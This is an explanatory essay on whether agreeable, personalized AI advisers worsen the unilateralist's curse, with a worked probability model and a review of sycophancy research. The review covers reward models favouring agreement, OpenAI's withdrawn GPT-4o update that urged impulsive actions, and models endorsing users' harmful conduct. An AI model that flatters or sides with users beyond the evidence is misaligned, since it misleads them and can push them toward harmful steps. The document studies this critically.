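# Can agreeable, personalized AI advisers make an over-optimistic actor more likely to act alone?

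## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why would an AI adviser matter to it?

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects all of them. If each goes by its own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because only one actor has to overrate it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model. AI advisers matter here because the actors may all consult the same one, and it may tell each of them what that actor was already inclined to think.

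In one of their cases, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation weighs the decision separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the planet's average temperature by almost one degree. The twentieth nation means well and may be right, but the other nations' refusals could not have changed the outcome, however many there were.

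In one real case, the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, when it had virtually no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits went on to ruin large stretches of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat, but Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to confide in them.

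### The model

N actors are each deciding whether to take the same step, whose true value to everyone is V\*. None of them knows V\*, so each forms an estimate, V\* + d, where the error d is drawn independently for each actor from the same distribution. F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, so F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. An actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

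Now let the step be harmful, so that V\* is negative. An actor refrains as long as its error is no greater than −V\*, which has probability F(−V\*). Because the errors are independent, all N actors refrain with probability F(−V\*)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Take V\* = −1 and normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. To act, an actor has to overrate the step by more than one standard deviation, and a single actor does that 15.9% of the time. Among two actors the chance that somebody does it is 29.2%. Among five it is 57.8%, and among twenty, the number in the climate case, 96.8%. (The paper has the chance passing 50% at four actors; the exact figure for four is 49.9%.)

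With enough actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead gets as close to 1 as one likes. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives a short proof. The chance that a single actor holds back, F(−V\*), is below 1, so the chance that they all hold back, F(−V\*) raised to the number of actors, approaches zero as actors are added. The only exception is a step so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

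By contrast, the group rarely misses out on a beneficial step. If V\* is +1, that happens only if all five actors underestimate the step's value enough to refrain, which occurs in about one in ten thousand cases.

The harmful case is so lopsided because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is a poor guide. If the same five actors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would take the harmful step 1.3% of the time, since errors in both directions largely cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, relies on this cancelling to show that a large group of voters will tend to be right together if each is right more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of that theorem. As a group grows, its average tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. If errors are normally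 distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 too high. Auction theorists call the same pattern the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates the prize wins it and pays too much.

Every actor in the model wants only the common good, but they disagree about what serves it. Their estimates are too high as often as they are too low, so the curse doesn't depend on optimism. The working paper therefore treats optimism bias separately. When the typical actor overrates a step, even a lone actor may well take a bad one, and the size of the group matters much less.

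The same reasoning applies in reverse when one actor can block what others want, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The actor with the lowest estimate of an initiative's value then decides the outcome, so good initiatives fail too often.

### Scatter, certainty and agreement

The optimist is the actor with the highest estimate in the group, whether or not that estimate is right. How far the optimist's estimate exceeds the others depends on scatter, the spread in the actors' estimates caused by their separate errors. In the worked example, the scatter has a standard deviation of 1.

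Actors who rely on the same source may make a shared error, meaning that they are all wrong in the same direction. When their estimates become less scattered, they converge, and they can converge on the truth or on a shared error. Either way the curse weakens, because five actors with identical estimates amount to one actor. In the example, the chance of a harmful step drops from 57.8% back to 15.9%, but in those 15.9% of cases all five are wrong and nobody is left to object. Real groups start somewhere between full independence and identical estimates, since actors seldom have fully independent information, as Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note.

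Over-optimism and overconfidence are easy to confuse. Over-optimism is overestimating a step's value, as when a nation puts the value at +0.5 and it is really −1. Overconfidence is being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the same nation thinks there is a 1% chance that the step is harmful. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1 and it has no other information, it should put the chance at nearly one in three. A pessimist can also be overconfident, and an actor can overestimate a step's value while being suitably unsure of its estimate.

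Sycophancy, in an AI system, is a tendency to support what the user already believes, wants or plans more than the evidence warrants, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a narrower definition from earlier studies, which covers only the user's stated or implied beliefs. The user's wants and plans matter at least as much as beliefs to the unilateralist's curse.

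Personalization means adapting answers to a particular user through memory, a profile, instructions or the conversation so far. It need not be sycophantic, since an adviser could use what it has stored about a user to point out a mistake they often make. But personalization and sycophancy have long seemed closely related. *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (Joshi, 2024) describes users of personal assistants as having to choose a setting between agreeableness and exposure to diverse perspectives.

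A person's leaning is which way they are inclined before taking advice. Polarization is a growing gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions, and depolarization is a shrinking one. Neither is quite the same as a change in scatter, which is how widely individual choices vary. The two groups' averages can move closer together while a few individuals remain extreme, and the curse depends on the most extreme individual.

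### From the curse to the adviser

The natural remedy for differing judgments is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, but Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles. Communication takes time and money, the actors may not know who the others are, and if the contested step is releasing dangerous information, sharing that information may amount to taking the step. Even fully briefed people often still disagree. An AI system that everyone consults could get around some of these obstacles. Twenty governments that never meet could still work from the same facts and the same list of objections.

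Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes how AI advisers could help humanity coordinate. If people trust their advisers, the advisers deserve that trust, and the advisers share a foundation of reasoning, then they would all warn against a runaway acceleration of AI development if the danger were real, and humanity could coordinate on that warning. In one of the essay's scenarios, developers have already largely solved sycophancy. Goldhaber's first listed reason for doubt is that they might not solve it, and advisers could then entrench each person's own beliefs with arguments that are convincing but unwise.

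Together, that doubt and the curse lead to an argument that does not seem to have been published in full. Goldhaber comes closest to making it but does not mention the curse. The argument has five premises, all of them testable.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Actors who consult the same adviser should end up with less scatter than actors who judge alone. | Do people who share an AI adviser come to agree, and could they agree on a mistake? |
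| 2. AI advisers are inclined to agree with the user they are advising. | Why do AI advisers side with their users, and does personalization make it worse? |
| 3. Users who lean in different directions therefore hear different answers from the same system. | The same question, in its part about personalization |
| 4. Scatter survives or grows, and each user becomes surer. | Do agreeable advisers push people's decisions further apart? Does being agreed with make people surer without making them right? |
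| 5. The optimist, who might otherwise have held back, acts. | How much could an agreeable adviser raise the chance that someone acts? Would the actor most inclined to act choose an adviser that agrees? |

Some theory supports the expectation that a shared adviser makes people more alike. In the model of *Human AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), users decide how much to tell an AI system about what they want. Users with common preferences accept its default output, those with less common preferences explain what they want, and the most unusual users do the work without it. The resulting output varies less than the users' preferences do. Writers on AI often treat this sameness as the danger; *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* calls for AI that improves people's thinking without making it uniform. Sameness would partly help with the unilateralist's curse, but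 the model is about tastes, while the curse is about estimates of a common value. The most unusual users in the model also don't use the shared tool, and an optimist may be one of them.

The least controversial part of the argument is that AI advisers agree too readily. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, a 2026 study in *Science* found that 11 leading language models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than humans did. Leaders had flatterers long before AI, and *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* draws the comparison with chief executives and presidents. The game theorists Robert Axelrod and Scott Page have modelled a more calculating flatterer, described in Michigan Ross' *Behind every overconfident leader might be a ‘rational sycophant’*. This adviser backs a plan that will probably succeed but has a negative expected value, because a rare failure would be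 catastrophic. By the time the failure comes, the adviser has usually collected the reward. Their model needs only one leader, but a single AI system, unlike a human courtier, can advise all twenty nations in the same week and agree with each.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and the evidence on it is divided. Batista and Griffiths support its milder form. They show mathematically that if an adviser gives ideal reasoners examples that fit whatever each already supposes, the spread of hypotheses across the population stays the same on average, while each person grows more certain of their own. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report evidence against the stronger form from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks. The chatbot favoured users' leanings and users became more confident, but the choices of people who had leaned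 in opposite directions moved closer together than the choices of people who had no chat. The effect probably depends a lot on how much real information accompanies the agreement, since the mathematical model includes none and the experiment apparently included a good deal.

The answer therefore depends on what the agreeable adviser is compared with. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it pulled people towards the middle less strongly, but it did not push them further apart than having no chat. An agreeable adviser could then leave a group safer than it would be with no adviser, but less safe than with a franker one. The experiment lends support to the claim that an agreeable adviser makes someone "more likely to act alone" only when the comparison is with a franker adviser.

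The last premise has a difficulty, because in the basic formula an actor's certainty doesn't affect whether it acts. An actor with an estimate of +0.5 takes the step whether it is nearly sure or barely persuaded, so encouragement changes nothing. Confirming a doubter's doubts also changes nothing, since the doubter was not going to act anyway. An adviser that merely amplifies what each user thinks would therefore leave P unchanged. Agreement can raise P above its level without an adviser only if something is holding the optimist back. The actor might want to act while its own estimate is still slightly below zero, in which case an adviser that sides with the wish could push the estimate above zero. Or the actor may refuse to act until its estimate is some way above zero.

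*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse affects only actors who naively follow their own estimates. A careful actor would reason that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that if nobody else acts, the others must all think the step is a bad idea, so its own favourable estimate is probably wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that people can usually follow it through. Partly for that reason, they propose a principle of conformity, which asks actors to hold back enough to cancel the curse, even though it might have restrained some of history's admired mavericks. Some of the simpler rules they consider work best if the optimists realize that they are the optimists, and an adviser that agrees with everyone gives them no sign of this.

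## How much could an agreeable adviser raise the chance that someone acts?

An adviser that only echoes its users can't make a harmful step more likely than if nobody had an adviser, but it can remove the protection that a neutral adviser would have given. In a simple extension of the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a harmful step is 57.8% without an adviser, 10.9% with a neutral one, and 57.8% again with a fully agreeable one. These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on settings chosen for simplicity and no published model appears to include both the unilateralist's curse and a sycophantic adviser.

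### Adding an adviser to the model

Actor i starts with the estimate V\* + e_i, where e_i is that actor's own error (called d in the basic model). All the actors consult the same AI system. The estimate it would give to someone who had expressed no view is V\* + c, where c is a shared error, the same for every actor.

The adviser's answer to actor i is a weighted average of the actor's view and the adviser's own estimate, with weight s on the actor's view. A neutral adviser has s = 0, and one that only repeats the actor's view has s = 1.

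answer = s(V\* + e_i) + (1 − s)(V\* + c)

answer = V\* + s·e_i + (1 − s)c

The actor then blends this answer with what it thought before, giving the answer a weight of w:

final estimate = (1 − w)(V\* + e_i) + w[V\* + s·e_i + (1 − s)c]

Now collect the terms. V\* appears with the weights 1 − w and w, which add up to 1. The actor's own error appears with the weights 1 − w and ws, which add up to 1 − w(1 − s). The shared error appears once, with the weight w(1 − s). The result is:

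final estimate = V\* + [1 − w(1 − s)]e_i + w(1 − s)c

The adviser therefore replaces some of each actor's own error with shared error. The amount depends on w(1 − s), the fraction of the final estimate that comes from the adviser's own judgment. That fraction is zero if the actor ignores the adviser or if the adviser only echoes the actor.

### Five actors, one adviser

As before, this example has five actors, a step with V\* = −1, and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor gives the adviser's answer half the weight (w = 0.5), and the adviser's own estimate is exactly right (c = 0).

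With a neutral adviser, the final estimate is −1 + 0.5e_i, so an actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds 2. Each actor has a 2.3% chance of an error that large, so the chance that at least one of five goes ahead is 1 − 0.9772^5, or 10.9%. If the adviser gives half the weight to the user's view, the final estimate becomes −1 + 0.75e_i. An actor then goes ahead if its error exceeds 1.33, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises to 38.0%. The table shows these cases and some variations.

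| Adviser | Error an actor needs to act | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57.8% |
| Neutral (s = 0) | 2 | 10.9% |
| Half agreeable (s = 0.5) | 1.33 | 38.0% |
| Fully agreeable (s = 1) | 1 | 57.8% |
| Fully agreeable to one actor, neutral to four | 1 for that actor, 2 for the others | 23.3% |
| Neutral, but overrates the step by 1 (c = 1) | 1 | 57.8% |
| Pushes users beyond their own view (s = 2) | 0.67 | 76.7% |

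Flattering one of the five actors more than doubles the chance that someone acts, from 10.9% to 23.3%. The chance is also 23.3% if four actors listen to a neutral adviser and the fifth never asks, because getting no advice has the same effect in the formula as hearing one's own view repeated.

The adviser with c = 1 rates the step as neither good nor bad, because its estimate is V\* + 1, which is zero. Averaging a person's estimate with zero halves it without changing its sign, so everybody who wanted to act still does. A neutral adviser protects the group only if it recognizes that the step is harmful.

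An adviser's error would also vary from one question to the next. Suppose it is as large as a typical actor's, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over many such questions, the chance that someone acts with a neutral adviser is about 24%. That is higher than the 10.9% with an error-free adviser, but less than half of the 57.8% with no adviser. The adviser helps even though it is no wiser than the people it advises, because it gives each of them a second opinion.

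If the adviser is badly wrong, agreeableness limits how much it raises the chance that someone acts. With c = 2, the adviser rates the harmful step at +1. A neutral adviser then raises the chance to 96.9%, a half-agreeable one raises it to 76.7%, and a fully agreeable one leaves it at 57.8%. The case against agreeable advisers therefore depends on a franker adviser usually being right about which steps are harmful.

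### How realistic are the weights?

Some experimental evidence supports the choice of w = 0.5. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city's grant programme. Participants made a forecast, saw a number labelled as advice from a personal AI assistant, and forecast again. Across all forecasts, they gave the advice a weight of 0.55 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.70). A different measure, averaged person by person, gave 0.41. Liu and Sinchaisri also note that earlier experiments support treating people's use of advice as a weighted average, as the extended model does.

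The risk is very sensitive to this weight. With a neutral and accurate adviser, the chance of action is 6.4% at w = 0.55 and 20.6% at w = 0.41. At the two ends of the interval it is 0.2% and about 26%. Students forecasting grant applications for course credit may also weigh advice quite differently from a government that has already put money into a plan.

Sometimes w may be close to zero. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final donation decisions did not differ from those of people with no adviser. This shows that a group can rate an adviser highly without changing its average behaviour. The advice may still have influenced individuals, since raising some donations and lowering others could leave the average unchanged.

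Advice also helps only if people ask for it. In ten of Liu and Sinchaisri's rounds, participants could see the AI's advice only if they typed a short code before a time limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, and only three obtained it every time. If the optimist is among those who don't ask, a neutral adviser is much less useful.

There is no comparable measurement of s, but there are rough guides. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from earlier tests that leading models give a sycophantic reply 50% to 70% of the time. If the adviser fully echoes each actor that often and is neutral otherwise, the chance that somebody acts is between 38% and 47%. The 38% is almost the same as the figure for an adviser that always gives the user half the weight, so it matters little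 here whether the flattery is constant or intermittent.

Not all of s is sycophancy, however, because a good adviser should take the user's view into account if the user knows something about the step. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from this reasonable updating by comparing how far a model's probability estimate moves when a named third person holds an opinion and when the user holds the same one. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the third person's opinion had an average effect equivalent to moving a 50% estimate to about 58%, and the user's opinion moved it to about 60%, so most of the shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. For a small Llama model from Meta, the corresponding figures were 48% and 63%, so nearly all of the shift did depend on that. The shifts can't be converted into values of s because these are small models and the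 users gave no numbers.

How much weight the adviser should give the user's view also depends on what the user does with the answer. A user with w = 0.5 already gives their own view half the weight, and an adviser with s = 0.5 raises that to three quarters. But if the user adopts the answer outright (w = 1), the same adviser produces an even split between the two views, and the chance of action is 10.9%. Setting s to zero everywhere would not be a sensible goal for developers, and it might be hard to approach without doing damage. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components inside a model, so suppressing one risks suppressing the other.

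### Restoring scatter and widening it

For any s between 0 and 1, the final estimate lies between the actor's first estimate and the adviser's own. If the adviser's own estimate of a harmful step is below zero, as it should be, an actor that also starts below zero will stay below zero. Everyone who acts after taking advice would therefore have acted without it, so the chance of action cannot exceed 57.8%, whatever the values of s and w.

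Similarly, agreement can preserve scatter that better advice would have removed, but it can't add to it. With w = 0.5, a neutral adviser cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, a half-agreeable adviser cuts it to 0.75, and a fully agreeable one leaves it at 1. This fits Batista and Griffiths's proof that confirming examples leave the average spread of hypotheses unchanged.

The results of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are what we would expect if s were between 0 and 1. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and even the extra-sycophantic one did not measurably widen it. That gap is only a rough proxy for scatter, but the results can be explained without assuming that the adviser drives people's views apart.

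The adviser widens scatter only if it pushes users past their own view and away from its own estimate, which means s is above 1 in the formula. Suppose an actor rates the step at −0.2 and the adviser's own estimate is −1. With s = 2, the adviser doubles the gap between the two estimates and answers +0.6. The actor averages −0.2 and +0.6 to get +0.2, and acts. With five actors, the chance that at least one acts is 76.7%. The same process moves a pessimist from −1.5 to −1.75, but that actor would not have acted anyway.

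This is strange behaviour for an adviser, since both it and the actor thought the step was harmful. It makes more sense if the adviser was agreeing with the actor's evident wish to go ahead, as when a minister says "I have doubts about this programme, but I'd love to be the one who launched it". So whether agreeable advisers can make the curse worse than it is without any adviser depends partly on whether they agree with the actor's judgement or with the actor's wishes.

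An adviser might instead magnify whatever leaning the user expresses. This would also spread the estimates out, but it would move them further from zero rather than from the adviser's own estimate. If the adviser multiplied every estimate by 1.5, −0.2 would become −0.3 and +0.5 would become +0.75. No estimate would change sign, so the chance of action would remain 57.8% as long as people act on any positive estimate.

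### The margin of caution

Magnifying an actor's leaning matters when the actor won't act on a barely positive estimate. An actor's margin of caution is how far above zero its estimate must be before it acts, and an actor that understands the curse has good reason to keep such a margin.

Bostrom and colleagues borrow the idea from auctions, where a sensible bidder guards against the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimate, a practice called bid shading. An actor facing the curse can do something similar by setting a threshold T and acting only when its estimate is above it. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the group the highest expected value. A step with the value V goes ahead with probability 1 − F(T − V)^N, so the task is to choose T to maximize the average of

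V × [1 − F(T − V)^N]

over all the values that V might have. They assume that these values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors do too.

Under these assumptions, a lone actor needs no margin. The best margin is 0.54 for two actors, 1 for four and, by the same formula, about 1.13 for five. The margin grows because an actor's decision matters only when everyone else holds back, and their holding back is evidence against the step. For an actor exactly at the best threshold, that evidence cancels its own favorable estimate, so the step's expected value is zero. When more actors hold back, the evidence against the step is stronger, and an actor needs a higher estimate to offset it.

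A margin also blocks some good steps. With five actors, a margin of 1 and a step whose true value is +1, nobody takes the step 3.1% of the time, compared with about 0.01% without a margin. The calculation also assumes that the actors know how many of them there are, how step values and errors are distributed, that their errors are independent, and that everyone else uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors would have different starting assumptions and be unsure how many others there are. So 1.13 is best read as a sign that a small group should be much more cautious than a single actor, not as a rule that anyone follows.

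Suppose instead that five actors keep a margin of 1 and have no adviser. For a step with V\* = −1, each actor now acts only if their error exceeds 2, and the chance that at least one of them acts is 10.9%. That is the same chance as with a neutral adviser and no margin.

If an adviser multiplies every estimate by 1.5 and the actors keep the same threshold of 1, any actor whose original estimate is above 0.67 will act, and the chance that someone acts doubles to 21.7%. With the optimal margin of 1.13, the chance rises from 8.0% to 18.4%. Everyone who acts already had a positive estimate before the advice, but some of them would have been too cautious to act without it.

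A factor of 1.5 is arbitrary, but repeated agreement could produce it. Suppose an actor knows that most steps are worth roughly nothing, so it discounts its first impression by half, and an impression of +1 becomes a best guess of +0.5. It acts only if its best guess is above +0.5. The adviser then repeats the actor's impression twice, and the actor mistakes the repetitions for two independent opinions. Under the same normal assumptions, three independent impressions that agree should be discounted by only a quarter, so the best guess rises from half of the impression to three quarters, a factor of 1.5. An actor with an impression of +0.7 would have held back at a best guess of +0.35, but now it acts at +0.525.

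The actor's best guess can't exceed its original impression, however many echoes it counts, so the factor can't exceed 2. At that limit, the chance that someone acts is 29.2%, which is nearly three times the original 10.9% but about half the risk in a group with no margin and no adviser.

Certainty has no effect in the basic model, but overconfidence could also affect what people do by lowering the margin they use. The optimal margin is smaller when estimates are more accurate, because the most optimistic actor is then less likely to be far wrong. If each of five actors counts one echo as a second independent opinion, they will think the variance of their errors has halved. The best margin for errors that small is about 0.81, rather than 1.13. But their errors haven't changed, so acting on the lower margin raises the chance of a harmful step from 8.0% to about 16%.

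The averaging formula can't show whether agreement makes people count their own opinion twice, which is a question about psychology. Under that formula, a fully agreeable adviser leaves the risk that someone acts at 10.9% for a group with a margin of 1. A neutral adviser would lower it to about one in 6,300, and an adviser that pushes users beyond their own view (s = 2) would raise it to 38.0%.

### What the model leaves out

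The five actors do not observe one another's decisions. In practice, the optimist can often see that others have passed up the same opportunity, which should count against going ahead. The optimal margin accounts for some of this, but only when all the actors use the same threshold. Suppose an actor learns that flattering advisers have made the others readier to act. If the others still hold back, their estimates must be very low, so the actor should become more cautious than before. An actor that consults only its own adviser would not know to make this adjustment.

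The model also covers only one answer, and the effect of further conversation depends on how people use what they hear. If they keep averaging, repetition helps. With a half-agreeable adviser, a second round reduces the chance of action from 38.0% to 17.5%, because each round adds a little more of the adviser's own estimate. If people instead treat each reply as fresh evidence, repetition can do great harm. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user starts out evenly divided about a yes-or-no question and states a view in each of 100 rounds. A sycophantic chatbot replies with whichever piece of evidence, true or invented, best supports that view, and the user updates as if the evidence were impartial.

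When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point in the conversation. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users reached that point than with an impartial chatbot. All the users started with the same belief, but in a sample of conversations with 80% sycophantic replies, some ended nearly certain of one answer and some nearly certain of the other. In this simulation, agreement alone made identical beliefs diverge, which one round of averaging can't do. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

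Finally, the actors take the adviser's answer at face value. A user who knew s could correct for the flattery. If the user's estimate is +0.5 and a half-agreeable adviser answers −0.25, the adviser's own estimate must be −1. This calculation works unless s is exactly 1, because a pure echo contains nothing of the adviser's judgment. Most people don't know s, though, and general suspicion is a poor substitute. It doesn't protect against a pure echo, which is harmless in the averaging model anyway, and it wastes good advice. An actor that halves the weight it gives to a neutral adviser, from 0.5 to 0.25, loses as much protection as if the adviser had become half agreeable. If all five actors do this, the chance of action rises from 10.9% to 38.0%.

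Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who suspect flattery and try to work out from the replies how much of it there is. Far fewer of these users became convinced of something false, but they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The risk declined from about 60% upwards, because flattery that frequent is easy to detect.

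## Why do AI advisers side with their users, and does personalization make it worse?

AI advisers side with their users partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate an answer a little higher when it agrees with the user. Giving the adviser information about the user usually makes it agree more. In tests, a stored profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by between almost zero and 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of question.

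### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give answers that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model gives those answers higher scores, and the language model learns to agree even if nobody asked for flattery.

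Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence for this. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

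In another test, Sharma and colleagues compared well-written answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

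A modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this happens in an idealized version of the training. It multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favors high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

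Suppose raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). If every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correcting answer earns another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that originally endorsed a user's false claim 30% of the time would then endorse it 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 5. A model that originally endorsed it 1% of the time would reach only 7%, even with β = 5. Training therefore increases agreement most when the model was already unsure, and it's likely to be unsure about the contested steps that give rise to the unilateralist's curse.

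The reward is for agreeing with the user, whatever the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour agreement with people on both sides of a question, even if the training data covers both. That would explain how one system could encourage a government that wants to release aerosols and also reassure one that doesn't.

Ratings don't always favour agreement, though. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from more samples made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Sharma and colleagues found that only some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was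 being trained on its reward model. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that human raters are the whole explanation. The researchers, at Meta, examined three datasets in which people compared AI answers, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

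The raters also differed a lot in how much they favoured agreeable answers. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of raters can therefore make its adviser more or less agreeable.

Developers also use AI models as raters, which can introduce another preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used criteria for 20 such values to train a small Llama model. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained with criteria that rewarded the values and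 36.9% when trained with criteria that rewarded their opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The updated model had flattered users, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Agreement that pushes a hesitant user to act can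 do more harm than having no adviser.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. When users rate replies to their own questions, a person who holds a mistaken belief also judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, because people favour answers that share their misconceptions. OpenAI's experience is consistent with that but can't confirm it, since the company changed several things at once.

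The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

The GPT-4o episode also shows that an adviser's agreeableness can change for many actors at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If five governments relied on the same system, they could all lose a frank adviser in the same weekend because of one bad update.

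### How common is agreement?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three kinds of prompt. In response to 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more.

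The second dataset had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The third dataset had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on one's own work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

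"49% more often" seems more likely to mean percentage points than a relative increase, because 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over a human rate of 0% can't be calculated. On that reading, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time when giving general advice, compared with 39% for humans.

For general advice and harmful acts, however, these rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, so they don't show how often models side with users overall. The median model took a clear side in response to only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. When models did take a side, it was usually the user's.

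Despite these limits, the measurement is unusually relevant to the unilateralist's curse because it covers actions as well as beliefs. Cheng and colleagues describe a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The reply takes the user's side even though it contradicts the user's stated belief.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the chatbot in their experiment was typical by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Each of their 30 decision tasks had two messages, one for each direction in which a user might lean. In a task about giving money away, for example, a user could lean towards giving little or nothing, or towards giving a substantial amount.

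This comes close to a direct test of the argument's third premise, that the same system gives different answers to users who lean in different directions. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. But the comparison used only opening messages, so it can't show what happens after weeks of conversation.

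In its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic is judging its own product, so outside tests are a useful check.

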